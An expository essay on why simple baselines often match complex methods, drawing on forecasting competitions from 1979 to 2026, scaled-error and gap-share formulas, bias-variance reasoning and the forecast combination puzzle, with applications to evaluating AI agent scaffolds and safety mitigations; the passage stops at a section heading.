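# Why simple baselines keep beating complex methods and what that means for AI agent and safety evaluations

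## What a baseline is and what counts as beating it

A baseline is the method researchers compare a new one against. In sales forecasting it may simply repeat last month's figure; in machine learning it is often an older or smaller model. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write quick baselines for 36 deep-learning results from leading scientific journals. The baselines matched or beat 12 of them. Forecasters have seen the same pattern since 1979, first in a comparison run by two researchers and from 1982 in competitions, although some complex methods have won clearly since 2018. The same question now applies to claims that an elaborate AI system design does better than a few plain retries, or that a new safety measure does better than a crude filter.

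A score on its own has no scale. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, makes the point with a score of 10%, which may be strong or poor depending on what people or other systems get on the same test. (The Network is a joint effort of nine countries and the European Union.)

An AI agent is a system that makes plans, works through several steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. This definition closely follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Most of today's agents run on a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. Engineers make the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, or harness, which consists of prompts, tools, memory and the control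 logic that determines the next step.

A safety mitigation is a change to a model or its deployment meant to reduce harm, such as a filter on its answers or extra training to refuse dangerous requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguard" for much the same thing. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, further training or more attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who do this badly may miss an ability that the model does not show under default settings, or may overfit, tuning their prompts to quirks of the particular test questions.

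### Kinds of baseline, from weakest to strongest

The weakest baseline is the null baseline, a method that does no real work. Ellington and colleagues call theirs a trivial predictor. It returns a constant, such as the average of the training data, or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. For an agent, the equivalent is a program that takes no action. A null baseline is useful for checking the test itself. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with users and tools. It scored 38%, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response to them as a success. A score of 35% was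 therefore no evidence that an agent could read the ticket rules. Even on a sound test, beating a null baseline shows little more than that a method does something.

A naive forecast repeats the last value or, in its seasonal form, the value from one season ago. It estimates nothing, but it uses the fact that in many series the near future resembles the recent past. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, consider well-chosen no-change forecasts hard to beat in many situations, sometimes because nobody knows enough to improve on them and sometimes because the situation is stable. In an extreme case, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, generated artificial monthly series from a known seasonal process and gave 24 months of each to an automatic program whose candidate models included the true one. The program's error was still 2.7 times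 that of the seasonal naive forecast. A method that beats the naive forecast has found some pattern beyond persistence and seasonality, but a simpler method might have found it too. For agents, the closest equivalent of the naive forecast is a single call to the model with only the task.

A simple but well-tuned baseline, such as a linear regression or a set of decision trees, can test whether a more complex method is needed. Tuning raises scores by itself, so a developer who tunes the new method but leaves the baseline at its default settings is partly measuring the effect of tuning. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific models, includes a baseline that only tunes hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. An agent that cannot beat this baseline has at best found better settings. All such tuning has to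 use data other than the held-out test set, which is reserved for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks breaches of this rule among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

A tuned baseline may still lose only because the new method had a larger budget. If an agent calls its model forty times per task, a fair comparison is with what forty plain calls can achieve. An equal-cost comparison gives both sides the same money, number of attempts or number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge). This is a condition on the comparison rather than another method, since any simple method can run under it. It tests whether the new method's gain comes from its design or its budget.

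How much budget matters will vary. On nine tasks, the automatic baselines of Ellington and colleagues closed an average of 88% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published model after one attempt with a 30-minute limit, and 96% after five hours of repeated attempts. With so few tasks, the difference is not statistically significant, and in most of the longer runs the language model could also read the published score. They also did not rerun the deep-learning models on the same budget, so their study does not compare the methods at equal budgets.

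The last kind of baseline is the best existing method. A developer who claims an advance on the state of the art has to beat it, preferably by running a working copy and not just by comparing against a number in an old paper. *Automating ML for Science* starts each task from a human-verified reproduction of the published baseline. This comparison can't show whether the field needed complex methods in the first place. Two complex systems can alternate as the best published method for years without anyone checking whether a tuned linear model beats both.

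The order is a rule of thumb for which kinds of baseline are usually harder to beat, but on τ-bench the weakest kind beat a working agent. It makes sense to report several kinds and to choose the strongest one to suit the claim.

Papers often also report ablations, which are easy to mistake for baselines. In an ablation, researchers remove one component from the finished method and measure how far the score drops. Suppose an agent with a planner and a critic solves 50% of its tasks, 44% without the planner and 45% without the critic. Both components help this agent. But five plain attempts with the same model might also solve 50%, and the ablations would not show this because each one keeps the rest of the design. The drop can also overstate a component's value if the developer tuned the other components to work with it and did not retune them after removing it.

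### Simple and complex

In forecasting, "simple" and "complex" usually refer to the number of parameters a method fits and the form of its model. A naive forecast fits none. Exponential smoothing, which averages past values, giving older ones less weight, fits a few, and a neural network may fit millions.

Green and Armstrong reject this way of counting. They call a forecasting procedure simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it, and the test is to ask those users to explain it. Their definition explicitly leaves out the number of variables and the effort of building the model. Splitting a forecast into many smaller ones and adding up the results therefore counts as simple, even though it creates more parts.

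The definition of complexity determines which studies count as evidence. Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers and found none in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. They also asked colleagues for studies that might contradict them, but added few of the replies to their evidence, typically because the colleagues had equated complexity with the number of variables. Some of those studies might well count if a method is defined as complex when it has more fitted and hand-designed parts than its baseline. This definition is cruder than Green and Armstrong's, but two people can apply it and get the same answer, and it also works for AI systems that no user fully understands.

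Counting fitted parameters doesn't always settle whether a method is simple. TimesFM-3, a forecasting network that Google released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters. Ebrahim and colleagues ran it on new series without fitting any of them, so it estimated no more from those series than a naive forecast does. It still belongs with the complex methods, because Google had already fitted its parameters on more than a trillion data points, and the classical methods have nothing comparable.

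An agent and its baseline can call the same language model, so the difference in complexity usually lies in the scaffold rather than the size of the network. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as a layer that mediates between the model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning. An agent may have a planner, a store of memories and several copies of the model in different roles, while its baseline may ask the same model five times and take the most common answer.

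### Scaled error

Forecast errors come in the units of the series, so an error of 5 may be tiny or enormous. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the error of the naive forecast. The result is the mean absolute scaled error:

scaled error = mean of |actual − forecast| over the test period ÷ mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the earlier data

Here yₜ is the value at time t, and m is 1 for the plain naive forecast and 12 for the seasonal one on monthly data. Percentage errors, the usual alternative, divide by the actual value, so they can't be computed when that value is zero, as it often is for a slow-selling product. Hyndman and Koehler tried the common measures on three ordinary series, including sales of a lubricant, and only the scaled error gave usable figures for all three.

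Suppose a shop sells 100, 106, 101, 107, 103 and 107 units from January to June. The absolute month-to-month changes are 6, 5, 6, 4 and 4, which average 5, so the scale is 5. The null baseline predicts the six-month average, 104, for every later month, and the naive forecast repeats June's 107.

| | July | August | September | Mean absolute error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 112 | 108 | 113 | | |
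| Null baseline | 104 | 104 | 104 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Naive forecast | 107 | 107 | 107 | 4 | 0.8 |
| New method | 110 | 110 | 111 | 2 | 0.4 |

The naive forecast scores 0.8 here rather than 1 because the scale comes from one-month-ahead errors in the first half of the year, while the scores come from the summer. A method with a scaled error of 0.9 would therefore lose to the naive forecast despite scoring below 1. Values several months ahead are often harder to predict than next month's, so a method can also score 1.2 and still beat the naive forecast. It is safer to enter the naive forecast as a competitor, as in the table. Green and Armstrong favour a related measure, the relative absolute error, which divides a method's error by the no-change model's error on the same forecasts. For the new method that is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

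A useless forecast can also have the lowest scaled error. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a product that sells nothing in about 70% of periods. A forecast of zero for every period had a lower scaled error than TimesFM-3 or any other method they tried, even though a shop that used it would order no stock. This happened because the average absolute error is smallest for a forecast at the median, and the median was at or near zero.

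An agent benchmark has no earlier months to set a scale, so the closest equivalent is to divide a method's failure rate by the baseline's. Suppose a new scaffold solves 50% of the tasks, a single plain call to the same model solves 35%, and plain retries at the same total cost as the scaffold solve 47%. The scaffold's failure rate is then 0.77 times the single call's (50 ÷ 65), but 0.94 times the retries' (50 ÷ 53).

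### The share of the gap

The other formula measures how much of a new method's advantage over doing nothing a baseline already delivers:

share of the gap recovered = (baseline − null) ÷ (new method − null)

Ellington and colleagues call this ratio "simple baseline strength". At 0, the baseline is no better than the null, and at 1 or above, it matches or beats the new method. The same formula works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. In the shop example, the naive forecast recovers (0.8 − 1.4) ÷ (0.4 − 1.4), or 60%, of the gap between the null and the new method.

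Suppose that an agent that takes no action scores 20% on the agent benchmark. The single call then recovers (35 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20), or half, of the gap between inaction and the scaffolded agent, and the equal-cost retries recover 27 ÷ 30, or 90%. A developer who reported only the single call could credit the scaffold with half of the improvement over inaction, but only a tenth remains after equal spending. These shares also depend on the null score. With a null score of zero instead of 20%, the single call would seem to recover 70% of the gap.

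The share becomes erratic when the new method barely beats the null. If the null scored 20%, the scaffold 22% and a baseline 23%, the share would be 3 ÷ 2, or 150%, even though the baseline and the scaffold differ by only one task in a hundred. Ellington and colleagues add that equal steps in the share need not be equally useful. The last tenth of the gap may be worthless, or it may determine whether an agent needs watching.

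## What forecasting competitions found from 1979 to 2026

In the 1970s the most popular statistical approach to forecasting was the Box-Jenkins method, named after George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. An analyst studies how the values in a series correlate with earlier ones, then chooses an ARIMA model, in which each value depends on past values and past random shocks. The analyst fits the model and revises it if the errors still show a pattern. In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series and found that Box-Jenkins outperformed exponential smoothing.

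Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tried many more methods on 111 series in 1979 and got the opposite result. Their naive baseline, Naive 2, removes the seasonal pattern from a series, repeats the last value and puts the seasonal pattern back. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that Naive 2's average percentage error was 1.4% lower than Box-Jenkins's, and that simple exponential smoothing did better than Box-Jenkins by 2.61%. These figures are probably percentage points of error, not relative gains. The gaps are small either way, but it was surprising that the elaborate method did worse at all.

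Makridakis and Hibon presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, and the published discussion was hostile. Hyndman quotes several of the speakers in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Maurice Priestley argued that accuracy depends on the model a series obeys and on the analyst's ability to identify it, which implies that a true model exists. Chris Chatfield suspected that the problem was the analysts, writing that "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Makridakis and Hibon replied to Priestley that the evidence contradicted his theory, and advised Chatfield to read some psychology on bias.

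Chatfield had a point, since Box-Jenkins relied on judgement and two experienced analysts could choose different models for the same series. But if a method needs rare skill to beat a naive forecast, most of its users will not get the benefit. The study's design was also weak because Makridakis and Hibon had run every method themselves, which is why Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) do not count it as a competition. The obvious way to answer the charge of incompetence was to let the experts run their own methods.

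### How smoothing, Theta and Comb work

Three simple methods recur in these tests. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of a series and updates it with each new value:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and software usually picks the value that would have given the smallest past errors. For the shop in the previous section (100, 106, 101, 107, 103 and 107 units), with α at 0.5 and a starting level of 100, the level moves to 103, 102, 104.5, 103.8 and finally 105.4. This last level is the forecast for every later month.

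Simple exponential smoothing ignores trends. Holt's version keeps a second running average for the trend and projects that trend forward. A damped version lets the trend fade with each step ahead. Comb, the main benchmark in the fourth competition, seasonally adjusts the series, forecasts it with all three versions and averages the three forecasts with equal weights.

Theta fits a straight line to the series, doubles each value's distance from the line, smooths the result, and averages the smoothed forecast with the extended line. The final forecast therefore climbs at half the slope of the line. For the shop, this gives 106.3, 106.7 and 107.2 for the summer months. Hyndman found the inventors' description of Theta highly complicated and confusing. Three years after Theta did well in a competition, he and Baki Billah showed that it amounts to little more than this average.

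On the shop's actual summer sales, the naive forecast had a mean error of 4, Theta 4.3 and smoothing 5.6. Any of them could have done best over three months of one series, so the competitions used hundreds or thousands.

### M1, M2 and M3

The first competition, now known as M1, appeared in 1982. It compared 24 methods, counting variants, on 1,001 series from demography, industry and economics, each with between 9 and 132 observations. Experts in the various methods produced the forecasts. Some methods took so much work that the experts ran them on only 111 of the series.

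The organisers drew four conclusions:

1. Statistically complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones.
2. The ranking of the methods changes with the error measure.
3. A combination of methods is on average more accurate than the methods in it.
4. Accuracy depends on how far ahead one forecasts.

A year later, Armstrong and Lusk (1983) published responses from seven outside experts, some of whom reanalysed the results, in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*. Robert McLaughlin, a business forecaster, measured how much of the actual change each model had predicted in 68 monthly series. The models looked useful compared with a plain naive forecast, with the best predicting 38% of the change, but only 6 of the 15 beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Most of what the models had predicted correctly was the seasonal pattern, which a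 much simpler method could also predict.

The organisers averaged six methods in two ways, once with equal weights and once with weights calculated from the methods' past errors. Equal weights did better, which Michael Geurts found odd because the calculated weights could have come out equal if that had been best. Everette Gardner was less impressed by combining, because the equal-weight average beat the individual methods on average percentage error and average rank but not on median error or squared error.

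Gardner also found some complex methods worth using. Rudolf Lewandowski's method, which let trends flatten out, had the lowest median error on the 111 series and was the best at long range. A Bayesian method had the lowest squared error. M1 showed that complexity brought no reliable gain, but this does not mean that every complex method did badly.

M2, published in 1993, tested whether human judgement and inside knowledge would improve forecasts. It had only 29 series, 23 of them from four companies. Forecasters could ask the companies questions, and they revised their forecasts after feedback. But the organisers had disguised the companies' figures by multiplying them by a constant. In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) doubt that judgement had a fair chance under those conditions. The results resembled M1's. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos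 (2020) report that simple models were more accurate than ARIMA in the 1979 study, M1 and M2.

M3 followed in 2000, testing 24 methods on 3,003 series, and Theta did best. According to Makridakis and Petropoulos, its average error was 2.46 percentage points below that of Naive 2, 1.31 below simple smoothing and 1 below Box-Jenkins. Box-Jenkins therefore beat Naive 2 by about 1.5 points, the reverse of 1979. The organisers still said that M3 supported their earlier findings. Hyndman is sceptical because the other top performer, ForecastPro, is not simple. It is a commercial program that chooses between smoothing and ARIMA models for each series.

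Neural networks did badly in M3, which had only one such entry, and in a 2006 follow-up. The follow-up tested more than 60 algorithms on 111 of the monthly series, and none beat the original M3 contestants. Hyndman blames the length of the series, since the longest had 126 observations, too few to fit a good network.

### M4: complexity starts to pay

M4 ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (2020) reports on 61 methods. The six entries that used only machine learning were all less accurate than the Comb average, and only one beat Naive 2. But the winner was a complex method, which broke the old pattern. Its error was 9.4% lower than Comb's, whereas the best method in M3 had beaten Comb by about 4%.

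The winner, Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Each series had its own smoothing equations, which tracked its level and seasonal pattern. The program divided each series by its level and seasonal pattern to put all the series on a common scale. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, could then learn from many series at once how the adjusted values tend to continue. To make a forecast, the program multiplied the network's output by the level and seasonal pattern. Smyl fitted the smoothing equations and the network together and averaged the forecasts of several networks.

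This design avoids the problem that held back neural networks in M3, which is that a single short series has too little data to train one. The network learns from thousands of series together, which forecasters call cross-learning, while smoothing handles what is particular to each series. The runner-up also used cross-learning. That team averaged mostly standard statistical methods, weighted by a machine-learning model that had learned from the whole collection which methods suit which kinds of series.

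Makridakis and Petropoulos concluded that complex methods were now well ahead of simple ones, and wrote that a long "forecasting winter" had ended. Sixteen methods had beaten Comb, six of them by more than 5%. The first cause they give is that full-time forecasters who could also program had replaced statisticians who forecast on the side. They also credit advances in machine learning and cheaper computing. One participant ran five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months to choose a method. The explanation is plausible, but the organisers proposed it after the competition, and M4 did not test it.

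The choice of baseline also matters. Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov came sixth in M4 with the median of four standard statistical methods, which involves no learning across series. Ebrahim and colleagues later rescored the leading M4 entries on 1,000 of the monthly series, using a scale on which Naive 2 scores 1 and lower is better. Comb scored 0.911, the median of four scored 0.858, and Smyl's hybrid scored 0.848. On these series, the hybrid's score was about 7% better than Comb's but only about 1% better than the median's, so the median achieved about 84% of the hybrid's gain over Comb.

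### M5: a clear win that few teams shared

M5 focused on a single business problem instead of a mixed collection of series. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten American stores, and teams had to forecast the next 28 days. Together with totals across products, stores and states, this made 42,840 series. Teams also got prices, holidays and the days on which stores accepted food benefits. The score was a squared version of the scaled error, with more weight for series that brought in more revenue. The competition ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from March to June 2020 and drew 5,507 teams.

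Exponential smoothing was the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks in the M5 competition. A program chose a smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than this benchmark's, and that the next four teams also improved on it by more than 20%.

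YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is Saturday or whether the price fell. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors remaining after the earlier ones. Im built 220 of these models on different groupings of stores and products, and forecast each series with the plain average of six. Most of the leading teams whose methods are known also used boosted trees, though the third-place entry averaged 43 neural networks.

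M5 was the first of the competitions in which pure machine learning beat every statistical benchmark, including the combinations. Its series were related, which made cross-learning easier than in M4. The winners also used prices and events, which the smoothing benchmark ignored, so part of their gain came from extra information. That part was probably not most of the gain, because when the organisers gave a smoothing method data on promotions and events, its error fell by only about 6%.

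The 50 best teams improved on the benchmark by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but by only about 3% for individual products, where sales are low and erratic. Only 48.4% of all teams beat a plain naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast, and 7.5% (415 teams) beat exponential smoothing. The last figure would have been 12.2% if every team had chosen its most accurate submission.

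### Is the extra complexity worth it?

Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster at the software company SAP, thought the organisers had passed over that 7.5% too quickly. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021), he provocatively suggests treating it as a rough prior probability, so that before seeing any results, a team should give itself a 7.5% chance of beating the benchmark. He concedes that many teams may have lost interest after one submission, but argues that it still takes more than a quickly assembled machine-learning program to beat exponential smoothing.

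Kolassa also compared squared errors series by series. The winner beat the benchmark on 58.5% of the series, and the benchmark beat all of the top five entries on 19.3%. The winners did best on expensive and fast-selling goods, which the score weighted most heavily.

Kolassa's other argument is that many improvements in accuracy would save no money because they would not change what a shop orders. Suppose a shop will sell three units of a product next week. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but if the shop has none in stock and can only order packs of eight, it will order one pack either way. At a European retailer Kolassa worked with, only 168 of 929 products came in single units, and 381 came in cartons of twelve. His argument relies on pack sizes rather than measured costs, and he asks for simulations with real delivery schedules.

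He does not think simple methods will always be enough. Walmart relies on steady low prices, which makes its sales easier to forecast by smoothing. A shop that constantly runs promotions could gain more from a model that includes them, because promotions involve quantities large enough to matter more than pack sizes.

One reply to the 7.5% figure is that a company can copy the winners rather than behave like a random entrant. The prize rules required most winners to publish their code, and Makridakis and colleagues point out that Im had little forecasting experience. A competent practitioner who starts from the published method should have much better odds than the average team. Kolassa accepts part of this argument, since boosted trees have done well in too many contests for luck to explain their success.

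But copying the algorithm is not enough. The public discussion on Kaggle centred on LightGBM, the boosted-tree program Im used, so many of the losing teams probably used it too. The winners also differed in how they grouped the data, averaged their models and checked them on past months. The organisers doubt that companies will adopt these methods quickly, because the software would have to reach the same accuracy without special tuning and at an affordable cost for millions of forecasts a week. Where that is impossible, the organisers recommend the simple benchmarks.

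### M6: live financial forecasts

Nobody could have seen the answers in M6, because teams were predicting future returns. From March 2022 to early 2023, they made forecasts every four weeks for 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like shares). For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100. They also submitted a portfolio, which the organisers scored by its return relative to its risk.

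Both benchmarks were about as simple as possible. The forecast benchmark, a null baseline, gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. The investment benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 23.3% beat the forecast benchmark, 28.8% beat the investment benchmark and 6.7% beat both. Three teams beat the forecast benchmark in all twelve rounds, but none beat the investment benchmark in every round.

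The 6.7% is what one would expect if forecasting skill and investing skill were unrelated, since 23.3% of 28.8% is 6.7%. Makridakis and colleagues also found no clear connection between the two. They add that one year is too short to separate skill from luck.

The best team's forecasts were only about 2% better than the constant benchmark, with an error score of 0.1565 against 0.1600. José Vilar scored 0.1573 with little more than averages. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) describes how he calculated how often shares and funds had landed in each fifth, did the same for each individual asset, and averaged the two. Shares swing more than funds, so they land more often in the top and bottom fifths, and accounting for this difference alone is enough to beat the benchmark. His averages achieved 77% of the best team's gain over the benchmark. He came eighth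 in forecasting and fifth overall.

Success rates were low partly because it is hard to keep people in a year-long contest. Of the 163 teams, 39 submitted once and never updated, and only 26 made a new submission in every round. All five forecasting prizewinners were among those 26, but across all teams the number of submissions was only weakly related to performance.

### A pre-trained network against classical methods

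Forecasters use the term "foundation models" for pre-trained networks such as Google's TimesFM-3. In the most recent test of one, which was not an M competition, Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with five classical methods: seasonal naive, Theta, automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and the average of the last three. They fixed their methods and five hypotheses in writing on 8 September 2026, before making any forecast. They then generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so that the series could not have been in the network's training data.

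Each of the five hypotheses failed or needed qualification. Automatic ARIMA beat the average of the methods' forecasts, partly because Theta failed badly on one of the seasonal processes. This contradicted the hypothesis that the average would beat every method in it, as averages so often had.

The nine processes and four series lengths gave 36 scenarios. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of them and a classical method in the other 20, but no classical method won more than 10. Ebrahim and colleagues then divided each method's error by that of the best method in the same scenario and looked for its worst result:

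| Method | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.22 |
| Average of three | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.50 |
| Theta | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.65 |

Someone who does not know what kind of series to expect would thus risk least with TimesFM-3, but this result is fragile. The researchers chose this worst-case summary after seeing the results. ARIMA's worst case came from series with only two years of data, where it was compared with a seasonal naive forecast that was given the length of the season. In a later version with more varied series, the classical methods had to test for seasonality themselves, and the worst cases were almost level at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. Four other foundation models had worst cases of 2.18 or more in the original design.

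The advantage also did not last at long range. For series that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 predicted a decline to 128 after 48 steps.

ARIMA had a clear advantage over TimesFM-3 on one kind of series. When the data came from a seasonal ARIMA process and covered at least four full years, ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on this process at every length. More than forty years after M1, the Box-Jenkins methods, which include ARIMA, were the strongest of the classical methods, though a program now applied them instead of an analyst.

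On real data the results were closer. On the 1,000 monthly M4 series, TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, level with the entries that placed fifth to seventh in 2018. That is good for a network that no one had tuned to those series, though its training data may have included some of them. The researchers also forecast 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had a scaled error of 0.54 and TimesFM-3 had 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

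### What a competition can settle

In a response to M1, Newbold, who had helped run the 1974 comparison, called it "The Competition to End all Competitions" and hoped it would be the last. He mainly objected that it compared procedures no sensible forecaster would use. For 22 of the 24 methods, a computer produced the forecasts without anyone looking at the data, whereas a real forecaster would at least plot the series and check for outliers. He also pointed out that nobody can draw a random sample of all time series, so a result on 1,001 of them supports no formal inference about the rest. He wanted to know why a method had failed on a particular series. When he and Granger had looked into such failures, they often found that a few outliers had led them to the wrong ARIMA model.

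Later competitions addressed the first complaint. People had months to study the data in M5 and M6, and most of them still lost to a simple baseline. Published code has also made it easier to find out why a method won. The sampling problem remains, because M4's 100,000 series are a collection that someone assembled and M5 covers only Walmart's shops.

The three latest competitions also show how much the answer depends on whether one asks about the field or its best member:

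| | Baseline | Ahead of the baseline | Winner's error below the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Comb | 16 of 61 methods | 9.4% |
| M5 | Exponential smoothing | 415 of 5,507 teams | 22.4% |
| M6 (forecasts) | Equal probabilities | 38 of 163 teams | 2.2% |

The error measures differ, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. In all three cases, the winner beat the baseline but most teams did not. M5 had the smallest share of successful teams and the largest winning margin. Simple methods are therefore still hard to beat on average, though the best complex methods beat them in some settings. Complex methods won most clearly when they had thousands of related series, long histories and useful data on prices and events. On share prices, and on single products that sell a few units a week, even the best teams beat the baseline by only 2 or 3%.

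## Why a method that fits more can predict worse

Each part a forecaster adds to a method can improve its fit to past data. But the forecaster has to estimate that part from limited data, so the estimate is partly wrong. The larger method predicts worse when these estimation errors reduce its accuracy more than the added parts improve it.

For squared errors, a short derivation separates the cost from the gain. Let the next value be y = f + ε, where f is the predictable part and ε is noise that averages zero. The forecast ŷ depends on the history the forecaster happened to see. Write Eŷ for its average over all the histories that the same process could have produced. The error then has three pieces:

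y − ŷ = ε + (f − Eŷ) + (Eŷ − ŷ)

Square this and take the average. The cross terms average to zero, provided the new noise is independent of the past data, which leaves

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the forecast

Nobody can forecast the noise. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and f, and it usually comes from leaving out something that affects the outcome. Variance is high when a different history would have produced a very different forecast.

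Suppose a shop sells 2 units more in December than in other months, and its sales vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of 6, so the noise variance is 36. Assume the forecaster knows everything except the December effect. Ignoring the effect adds a squared bias of 4 to the noise, so the expected squared error is 40. Estimating it from n past Decembers removes the bias but adds a variance of 36/n. With four Decembers the error is 45, which is worse than ignoring the effect, even though the effect is real. The two methods tie at nine Decembers, and with twelve, estimating has the lower error, at 39. If the true effect were 6 units, two Decembers would be enough for estimating to do better.

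The largest effects are usually the easiest to find, so a method tends to include them early as it grows more complex. Parts added later remove smaller biases, but each adds about as much variance as the first. In a linear regression, each fitted coefficient raises the expected error by roughly the noise variance divided by the number of observations, so twenty coefficients fitted to 100 observations raise it by about a fifth of the noise variance. Variance is probably also why the automatic program in Ebrahim and colleagues' test lost to the seasonal naive forecast, even though the true model was among its candidates.

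### The forecast combination puzzle

Fitting even one number to past data can make predictions worse. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for averaging two forecasts of the same quantity, and showed that the weighted average generally has a smaller squared error than either forecast, even when one is clearly worse (Wallis, 2011, *Combining forecasts*). But in practice, weights calculated from past errors have often done worse than a plain average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

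Take two unbiased forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The covariance is 0.5 × √1.2, or about 0.548. A forecaster puts weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second. Because the weights add up to one, the combination is also unbiased, and its error variance is

V(w) = w² + 1.2(1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) × 0.548

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the best weight:

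w* = (1.2 − 0.548) ÷ (1 + 1.2 − 2 × 0.548) = 0.652 ÷ 1.105 ≈ 0.59

At this weight the variance is about 0.815. Equal weights give (1 + 1.2 + 2 × 0.548) ÷ 4, or about 0.824. The better forecast alone has a variance of 1, so the plain average achieves about 95% of the possible reduction in variance.

So far the forecaster has known the variances and the correlation. Now suppose the forecaster has to estimate the weight w from n past pairs of errors, e₁ and e₂. The combined error is e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂), so a mistake in w changes it more when the two errors are further apart. The variance of e₁ − e₂ is 1.105, the denominator above. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the next errors, estimating it adds 1.105 times the variance of the estimate to the variance of the combined error. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) derives this term.

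The weight that would have minimised past squared errors is the slope from a regression of e₂ on e₂ − e₁. The residual is the error of the best combination, which has variance 0.815. By the standard formula, the variance of the slope is then about 0.815 ÷ (n × 1.105). Multiplying this by 1.105 gives the error variance that estimation adds, about 0.815/n. This agrees with the rule of thumb in Elliott (2011), *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, that estimating weights for m forecasts raises the error variance by a share of roughly (m − 1)/n.

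| Past errors | Estimated weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| 90 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 200 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| Unlimited | 0.815 | 0.824 |

Estimating the weights beats using equal weights once 0.815/n falls below 0.009, the gap in error variance between the best weights and equal weights. That takes roughly 90 past errors, or more than 22 years of quarterly forecasts. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent across quarters and that their variances and correlation stay constant. Even unlimited data would reduce the error variance by only 1.1% compared with equal weights.

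The break-even point depends mainly on how far the best weight is from one half. If the second forecast had an error variance of 3, the best weight on the first would be about 0.94, and a weight estimated from a handful of past errors would beat the plain average.

A compromise is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance and ignore the correlation. Here that puts a weight of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55, on the first forecast and gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.817. This weight is slightly wrong but much easier to estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating it adds only about 0.2/n to the variance, so it breaks even with equal weights after about 30 past errors instead of 90. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, recommend ignoring the covariances for this reason. They attribute the puzzle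 to the problem worked through above, error in estimating the weights from a finite sample.

Claeskens and colleagues checked the account by repeatedly simulating 30 observations from a known process and combining two forecasts of the next value. When the two forecasts were about equally good, estimating the best weight typically raised the error variance by 3 to 4% over equal weights. The approximation predicts this too, because equal weights are then nearly optimal and estimating the weight adds about one part in 30 to the error variance. When the forecasts differed greatly in quality, estimating the weight cut the error variance by up to about 15% compared with equal weights.

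### How often real forecasts are similar enough

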